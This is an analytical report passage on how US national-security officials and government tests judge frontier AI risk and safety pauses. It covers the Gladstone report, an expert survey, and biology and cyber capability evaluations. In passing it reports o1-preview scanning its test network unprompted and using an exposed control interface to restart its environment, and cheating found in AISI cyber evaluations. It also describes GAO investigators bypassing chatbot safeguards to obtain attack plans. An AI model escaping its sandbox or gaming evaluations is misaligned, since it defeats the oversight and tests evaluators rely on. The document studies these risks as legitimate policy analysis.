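The report's first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN when confirming that it had commissioned the report (Egan, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*). The commission shows that a weapons bureau was willing to pay $250,000 to have the question studied, but not that it agreed with the report's conclusions.

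The interviews are hard to assess from outside because Gladstone chose whom to talk to and left most of the people it quoted unnamed, which is understandable for employees who were criticising their own companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of those employees' fears. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's worries, pointed out that a sceptic could take the three people quoted on the lack of safeguards to be the three most worried out of 200. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their company was unprepared.

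The report's best-known figure is an estimate of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone asked technical staff at AI companies, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report describes these estimates as informal and probably biased. One of the Harris brothers later said that only five to ten people had answered, according to Krietzberg. No such incident happened in 2024, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80% chance of no incident.

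Other critics questioned the remedies. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would simply drive open-source developers to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg there was "a lot of hype" around AI but also real threats. He liked the five lines of effort, but he doubted that AGI was near and opposed shutting AI down.

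Beall left Gladstone on the day the report was published to start a political fundraising group that sought AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, which gave sceptics another reason to see the report as advocacy. He later testified to Congress. Gladstone defended the report by saying that government experts had tested its work and that the plan left details to regulators. The report itself says that some of its recommendations might be flawed and need expert review.

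There is some evidence that Gladstone toned its report down. In a 2025 comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI", but he didn't say who had resisted. He added that by 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 he would have been lucky to find one person who did.

### What the government did with it

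The State Department didn't answer when TIME asked whether it had added AI to the risks the bureau monitors. The White House responded to the report by citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but not to ask permission for them. Congress has not created the licensing agency. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's plan, *Winning the Race*, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), treats much regulation as an obstacle to remove, but it directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

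The Harrises' account of their early briefings may be more useful to a developer than anything the government did with the report. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team or department was responsible for them, and the brothers did not find a bureau whose job covered the problem until late 2021. If a company pauses, officials may likewise believe the finding that prompted the pause but do nothing, because none of them is responsible for acting on it.

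### From licences to a superintelligence project

A year later, the brothers used much the same threat assessment to argue for a very different response. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how the US government could build superintelligence with private companies and keep China from getting it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading companies.

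By then Harris and Harris had better evidence about control. In one test of hacking skills, OpenAI's o1-preview model had to recover a piece of text from a sealed software environment, which failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network without being told to and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed. It used the interface to start a new copy of the environment, set up to print the text. Harris and Harris also discussed the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system with 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies. Typical estimates ran from 10% to 80%, with no noticeable difference between people who had a financial stake in the companies and people who didn't.

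Estimates like these would seem to favour a pause, as would the brothers' view of the American lead. They write that until the companies are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading American developers, and that faster American progress could help China as much as the United States, or more. In the gain-and-loss rule, v would then be close to zero or even negative, and the country would lose almost nothing by halting to repair security.

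Harris and Harris call for speed instead, because they consider Chinese developers serious competitors even if they steal nothing. They want the United States to delay China's progress, including through offensive operations, and secure its own research before pushing on towards a superintelligence it could control. That sequence leaves some room for a delay on security grounds, but they want construction of a secure data centre to begin within months. Existing data centres are highly vulnerable to attack. A former special forces operator judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and the facility's security chief expected repairs to take at least six months.

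They also want the project's leaders to be able to halt development if there is a serious security breach, evidence that control will be too difficult, or signs that oversight is failing. Until the control problem is solved, the project should favour the narrowest tools that would preserve an American advantage. Better intelligence on China might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all. Two of the three conditions for halting would fit a company's reasons for a safety pause, but in this plan the decision belongs to a project under government supervision.

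The biggest change from 2024 concerns China. The earlier plan ended with international law and an agency to verify compliance, but in 2025 the brothers wrote that no national-security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that a project of this size would use too much energy to hide. But they want chips that can prove compliance without requiring trust, and they think those are years away.

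The same alarm can lead officials away from a pause, as one interview shows. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that if legislators knew how compromised one AI company might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down". Harris and Harris explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies, not closing them. An agency that sees a threat may likewise prefer to take over the work, and a developer that reports a frightening finding could lose some control over its model.

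### Other commissioned assessments

Loss of control also appears in more cautious assessments that governments requested. RAND wrote its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the Department of Homeland Security, after a 2022 law required the government to study such risks. The report treats AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely, but it also includes the possibility that humans lose power to AI systems.

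The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 30 countries backed, discusses loss of control at greater length. Its experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time could not cause it, but disagreed widely about how likely it was in the coming years. They made no policy recommendations. An official could accept every finding in either document without supporting a ban on large training runs, which was the Gladstone report's own recommendation.

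## What national-security practitioners say about AI risk

The Gladstone report gave its own conclusions and quoted a few unnamed people, so it could not show how widely security professionals share such worries. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed a larger group. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions.

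### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. It collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly online but 16 by interview, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. Of the 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council.

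Among those with government service, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Only 9% (about nine people) had worked at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and 6% (about six people) at the FBI. The survey therefore provides little evidence about views at CAISI or the FBI, though a pausing developer would probably deal with both. CAISI would try to repeat the developer's test, and the FBI worries about theft of the model weights.

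### Misuse and loss of control

When IST asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51%, and security flaws in AI systems tied with humans gradually ceding agency to AI at 39%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international AI specialists, found that weapons and cyberattacks were also their most common top concern, though only 26.8% chose them from a list of 24 risks.

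The 72% vote could support either a threat reading or a lost-advantage reading of any finding about misuse, because the word "adversarial" allows both. An official who fears what China will do with AI may conclude that the United States should stay ahead, and respondents did worry that rival systems would erode American technological superiority.

Respondents disagreed widely about loss of control. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. However, the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the ends of that range rather than around the median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly".

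The median probability respondents gave for the event was 33%, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 33% or more, and a quarter gave 75% or more, so the share who thought the event more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half.

It is also unclear how serious an event respondents had in mind. The full report describes it as AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain control. An AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend fits only the first description. Respondents' answers about catastrophe suggest that many were thinking of something survivable. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050,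 and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. They split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come first. Several wrote that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. A triggering finding would be such a sign, so these answers support the Harris brothers' account of officials who believed a warning but left it to someone else.

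### The 61% who are over their own limit

IST asked respondents how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was, and the highest risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. In its most prominent result, IST reports that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

This comparison is the part of the survey closest to the question of a pause, because it weighs the danger against the lead. But the 61% is a share of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. The headcounts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give.

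| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

So about 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample, put the risk at or above their threshold. But the report's foreword refers to "a majority of respondents", and the press release to a majority of national security experts. A heading in the appendix says that most experts place the risk above their threshold, which is wrong even for the 56.

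The nine people in the second row are doubtful cases because respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and the limit at 4% has a risk estimate below their limit, but both answers fall in the 1% to 5% range, so IST would count that person as "at or above".

Nobody knows what the other 55 would have answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 31%, if all of them were within their limits, to 80%, if none were. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit, but they were not necessarily comfortable with the risk. IST's sample was not random, and even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, enough to take the 61% below half.

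Respondents can also consider the risk of catastrophe too high without expecting a catastrophe. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%, so any of them who see a 2% chance of catastrophe think the risk exceeds their limit. At the other extreme, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had suggested that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk rather than lag behind a rival, and apparently a few practitioners already tolerate that much risk.

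The comparison still doesn't show what respondents would do about the risk. It gives some information about the harm (H) and the value of the lead (v) in the gain-and-loss rule, but none about how far one company's pause would reduce the danger (d). A respondent who is over the limit might prefer tougher testing, a treaty or a secure government project to a pause.

### Speed, safety and the question IST didn't ask

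IST's chapter on policy reports no question about a pause, whether by one developer or by all of them. The closest question is about balancing the speed of AI development against safety. On that question, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. The gap between the last two groups is three or four people, though the foreword describes the result as a tilt towards caution. Strong opinions were less evenly divided, with 12% strongly prioritising safety and 2% speed.

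Respondents also rated ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Testing and evaluation ranked first, with 74% rating it at least four out of five according to one part of the report and 79% according to another. Technical safeguards were close behind. The other measures reported were monitoring, emergency preparedness, operational governance and international coordination. The six measures reported did not include a halt to development, and all of them allow it to continue.

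International coordination scored worst, which is discouraging for a coordinated slowdown. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Many respondents evidently think such agreements are worth attempting even though they doubt coordination works. They also backed firm prohibitions on some uses of AI. For example, 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67% would bar autonomous cyber operations. These limits apply to how armed forces and agencies use AI, so a company could respect all of them while training ever larger models.

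IST asked respondents which of four kinds of AI they would prioritise, combining high or low autonomy with a general or narrow purpose. The result most favourable to a pause is that only 10% would give priority to highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, which are roughly what frontier developers are trying to build. General systems with low autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy got 28% each, and 22% chose narrow systems with low autonomy. A developer that paused work on a highly autonomous general model would be delaying something that few of these practitioners put first, but the result does not show that they want a company to stop building it.

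The rest of the policy chapter is about AI's benefits. More than half of the respondents named health and medicine, and around 30 named faster scientific discovery. Others hoped for material abundance or better education. A long pause would delay all of these, so an official who shared these hopes would count the delay as a reason against it.

The written answers contain a sharper disagreement, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call "whether to race or restrain". Some respondents emphasised winning the competition. Others would move resources into arms control even if that meant the country giving up raw capability. One complained that leaders had focused too much on risk and so limited innovation, while another expected AI to become more dangerous sooner. IST doesn't report how many respondents took each side. It describes a majority who see the opportunity in preventing conflict and "a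 vocal minority" who insist on American primacy, but adds in the same passage that no single theme had a majority.

One respondent questioned the usual picture of the race and suggested that the decisive contest may be over which models become the default for governments, armed forces and businesses in third countries. If so, withholding a finished model could lose a developer foreign customers for good, while a short delay in training the next one might do very little harm.

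### The cyber and biology specialists

Respondents could answer extra questions about their own fields. The 42 who took the cybersecurity questions, most of them specialists, were the most hopeful about AI but also among the most alarmed. Of these, 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defence, but 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. Their greatest concern was AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons, which 90% rated a high or critical risk, and 92% believed that AI agents can already find such flaws by themselves.

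These answers support seeing AI both as a threat and as an advantage that a pause could take away. Attacks that come faster than defenders can respond were the most common worry, at 70%, and several respondents thought that poorly funded water, rural power and municipal systems were most exposed. A pause would give the operators of these systems time to patch them. But respondents also hoped AI would help those operators catch up, and the operators would lose that help if a company withheld its model from everyone. Letting selected defenders use the model during the pause would address both concerns, but more people could then leak or misuse it.

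None of the cyber respondents were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. On regulation, 85% wanted oversight in place before systems reach the capabilities in question, and 93% favoured some kind of standard, though none of the standards they chose requires a developer to stop. The press release describes the 93% as supporting "mandatory regulations", but only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Another 36% preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, and 31% preferred sector standards alone.

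Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. About half (52%) thought AI favoured attackers, and 12% thought it favoured defenders. A third said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and another 37% expected this within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

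That contrast could mean that security specialists understand attackers better, or that they underestimate how hard the laboratory work is. The respondents disagreed about this. Most accepted that AI can design pathogens, but many insisted that the real obstacle is growing, storing and spreading them. This group would therefore be sympathetic to a developer that paused over biological uplift, but would also ask whether the developer's test had measured practical help or only knowledge.

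### Doubts about the companies' word

In another set of written answers, respondents complained that the government lacks the expertise to judge AI systems, has no independent way to test frontier models, and relies on the companies that sell them. Geller (2026) put this complaint in the headline of *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*. Some respondents suspected that companies use the government's ignorance to shape policy for profit, and others distrusted the companies' marketing.

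Most of this criticism is about exaggerated claims of usefulness, but it applies equally to claims of danger. If a company announces that it has stopped because its model is too good at hacking, a sceptical official may take the announcement as advertising. A developer that wants officials to see the model as a threat will probably have to let government testers repeat its work, and these respondents doubt that the government has enough testers.

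Experts outside this sample also think institutions are unprepared. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, found that foreign policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is ready to govern the AI that could be coming.

### How far the survey can be trusted

The survey's percentages should not be read as those of the security establishment, because the respondents may be better informed than the average official and also more worried. More than 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. People who agree to spend up to 50 minutes on a questionnaire from IST, a think tank that works on AI risk, are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. IST says that it used a convenience sample and that people who consider AI an important policy issue are likely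 to be over-represented. It also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour the first options.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, is an advocacy organisation that in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. IST states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and the almost even split between speed and safety is unlikely to be the result a campaigner would have wanted. But the publicity makes the respondents sound more united behind restraint than they were, because it uses the 61% figure loosely and misreports the 93% figure.

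IST closed the survey on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that a model under evaluation had broken into another company's systems. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. They probably would have raised estimates of loss of control, although nobody has asked the same people again. The White House's 18-day halt on two Anthropic models fell within the survey period, but IST had already settled its questions, so the survey did not ask practitioners about an actual halt.

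### Former officials who want a ban

Some former officials have gone further and publicly called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They signed the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, which calls for the prohibition to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, signed it. CBS News reported that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, did too. Seven former members of Congress, from both parties, also signed.

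Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also quotes two signatories with security backgrounds, Jon Wolfsthal and Mark Beall. Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, wrote that superintelligence "must not be unleashed" until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Beall co-wrote the Gladstone report.

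The statement calls for a ban rather than a safety pause, and it doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how it would bind China. Its signatories also differ on what it means, since the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a moratorium "in the usual sense". Mullen's signature shows that a former head of the American military can regard a halt as compatible with national security, which some versions of the backlash argument leave out, but it isn't evidence that he would welcome one company stopping alone.

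Other former officials express alarm without asking for a halt. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), Dean Ball and a co-author, who guided AI policy under presidents of different parties, warned of immediate risks to national security and, in the same passage, described a contest with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future.

An agency's views are hard to infer from people who have left it. Mullen retired in 2011 and Rice left the National Security Council in 2017, years before the first models that worried the Harris brothers, so neither signature reflects a view of today's AI formed in those posts. However, former officials can say things their successors can't, and some will return to government under a later administration.

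Private worry inside an agency may not change what the agency does. Nearly half of the survey's respondents with government service had worked at the Pentagon, whose January 2026 AI strategy says moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write in the survey's foreword that practitioners have judged AI correctly but that this has not been enough to move their institutions.

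Anonymous answers from serving officials would be better evidence, and IST has some. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch that many respondents currently work in government. IST hasn't published how many or compared their answers with those of former officials, though it has invited other researchers to analyse the data. If serving officials favoured speed and former officials favoured safety, the survey would support the backlash argument.

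## Tests of biological and cyber capability

A developer that pauses will usually point to a test result, and officials will want to know what the test measured. Testers use four methods: they ask the model expert questions, compare people who have the model with people who don't, let the model act on its own in a simulated computer network, or try to get past its safeguards (red-teaming).

All of these tests require an existing model. By the time a worrying result arrives, the developer has usually done most of the training, so the result matters first for deciding who should get the model. It supports a halt in training only if there is some further risk, for example that spies could steal the weights or that the next model might be ready before the safeguards are.

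### Biology on paper

Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Experts wrote the questions, which are hard to answer with a search engine. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them.

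A low score on such a set is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to help anyone much. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer and may lack the manual skill to use a right one.

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a group with only the internet, give both groups the same task and measure the difference in their results, which is called the uplift.

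Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which graders then scored. Participants with only internet access averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Graders can judge whether a plan looks complete, but not whether the person who wrote it could carry it out.

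*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is broader, covering eight sets of computer-based tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of them. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, the assisted beginners beat the experts. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the participants were probably not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

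Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had studied more than 30 of them by the end of 2025. It found that a model made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for a difficult virology task.

### Biology at the bench

The evidence differs for hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting five tasks that model steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was how many participants completed the core sequence of tasks.

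In the group with AI models, four of about 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of about 77 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that using a model made success less likely, to 2.62.

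The trial found no clear uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule out a worrying amount of it. The results do suggest that the four-fold and five-fold effects found on paper are much smaller in the laboratory. Many of the biology respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had raised this doubt, pointing to practical obstacles. The models in the trial also date from mid-2025 and are far behind those of late 2026. A biodefence office would learn more from repeating the trial with current models, and with enough participants to produce more than a handful of successes, than from another question set.

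Developers have had to act before anyone had that evidence. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. Both companies released their models anyway, with added filters and monitoring.

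Restricting a model's dangerous answers is easier to defend than halting training when test results are this uncertain. Nearly all users can still use the model, and a working filter removes most of the risk unless someone steals or downloads the weights.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools. The protection might not last, though, because someone could train the model further on the omitted material. A biodefence official therefore has the strongest reason to want a halt just before a developer publishes the weights of a model that gives strong biological uplift.

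### The covert test of four chatbots

Officials who distrust companies' own tests now have a government test to consult. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms, and obtained from each one what GAO called "verified, feasible" plans for attacks.

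After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. Neither scenario was biological. Every platform gave specific targets, times and methods in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The investigators got the plans by bypassing the platforms' safeguards, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) also noted in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO has not said publicly which company's platform produced which plan.

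Red-teaming of this kind can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it holds, since the next tester may be more skilful or more patient. GAO's test also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried to write the same plans without a chatbot. An earlier RAND exercise on biological attacks, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), included that comparison. It found no statistically significant difference in viability between the plans of teams with access to a model and those of teams with only the internet. The exercise used models from 2023, so its null result is weak evidence about the ones that GAO tested.

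GAO's finding is a better argument for repairing the safeguards, or for withdrawing a product until its developer has repaired them, than for a training pause. It is a weak argument for a pause because the four platforms were already on sale, and stopping work on their successors would not change them. Company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

### What biological help is worth to a state

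The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A government that keeps to the treaty can't use a model's biological capability to make weapons, so it gives up no military option if a developer withholds that capability.

Even a government willing to cheat would gain less than a terrorist group. The trials measure uplift for beginners, and a state can already hire virologists, build laboratories and wait years for results. The exception would be a model that helped experts do something new. A covert state programme like the Soviet one might value such a model highly, and trials with beginners would not detect that ability.

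The same ability has large peaceful uses. Help with a failed experiment is useful to vaccine developers as well as to people who intend harm, and biodefence laboratories need to understand dangerous pathogens to detect and treat them. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the general point that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. A long halt in training would delay the medical benefits as well as the risks. An official with no interest in offensive use could still object to that delay, and might prefer to give vetted laboratories the full model and the public a filtered one.

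### From a weak network to a hardened one

How much a model helps beginners matters less in hacking than in biology, because models can now do much of the hacking themselves. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Each tests one skill. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, so testers also build "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must find its own way from a starting point to a goal.

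AISI's smallest corporate range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

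The table gives AISI's range results in the order in which it published them.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
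| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring results on The Last Ones are imprecise because each version made only ten attempts. The newer version succeeded six times and the older one three, which *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* presents as a clear advance. But a model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had passed before, is better evidence of progress.

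The Last Ones was also an easy target. It had a planted route for models to find, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already gained access to. AISI advised organisations to take basic precautions: install updates, control access and keep good logs. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave selected organisations early access so that they could look for flaws in their own software. That response is proportionate to the result, because simple repairs would protect the targets most at risk.

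The institute built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI wanted to see whether a model could get through a well-designed network if the builders had not deliberately left a way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

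Two OpenAI models did so the first time AISI used the range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run and describes a "rapid advance in cyber capability" since April. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

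Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was monitoring it or responding. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Zero Energy therefore tests what an intruder can do once inside, and provides much less evidence about breaking in from outside or avoiding detection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

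GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs against this network, which shows that it is reliable there. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be no more than about one in twenty. But the runs can't show how often it would succeed against other networks. Real company networks are mostly larger and include cloud services and staff who make mistakes, which gives an attacker more to search through and also more ways in.

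Other tests give a less complete victory. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests models for developers, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. The progress is large, and the model still has limits on real products. (It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

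A failed test can understate what a model is able to do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or better instructions, and AISI has found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power. Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the December results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. An agency relying on a result therefore needs the record of what the model did as well as its score.

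### What the hacking results argue for

A hacking test result can trigger a pause under a company's own rules. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI judged that its December results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework said the company would halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

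OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating in November, a few days after AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI tightened the safeguards on the public version and kept a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. The result that looks most like a reason to stop therefore came with a restricted release.

Whether that was enough depends on how long the restriction keeps the ability from attackers. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, some time in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, without its safeguards. AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will also reproduce the jumps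 in ability that began with Mythos Preview, so the delay could be longer.

Defenders can make better use of that delay if they have the model themselves. This supports the recommendation in *Converging Risks* to delay and restrict broad access to abilities that favour attackers while using AI for cyber defence.

Halting training, by contrast, delays the next increase in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier its estimate had been eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At the faster rate, a three-month halt would delay an increase of about 56% in the length of those tasks. That would give the NCSC three more months to prepare for worse attacks, but it would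 also make a military cyber unit wait longer for a more capable tool.

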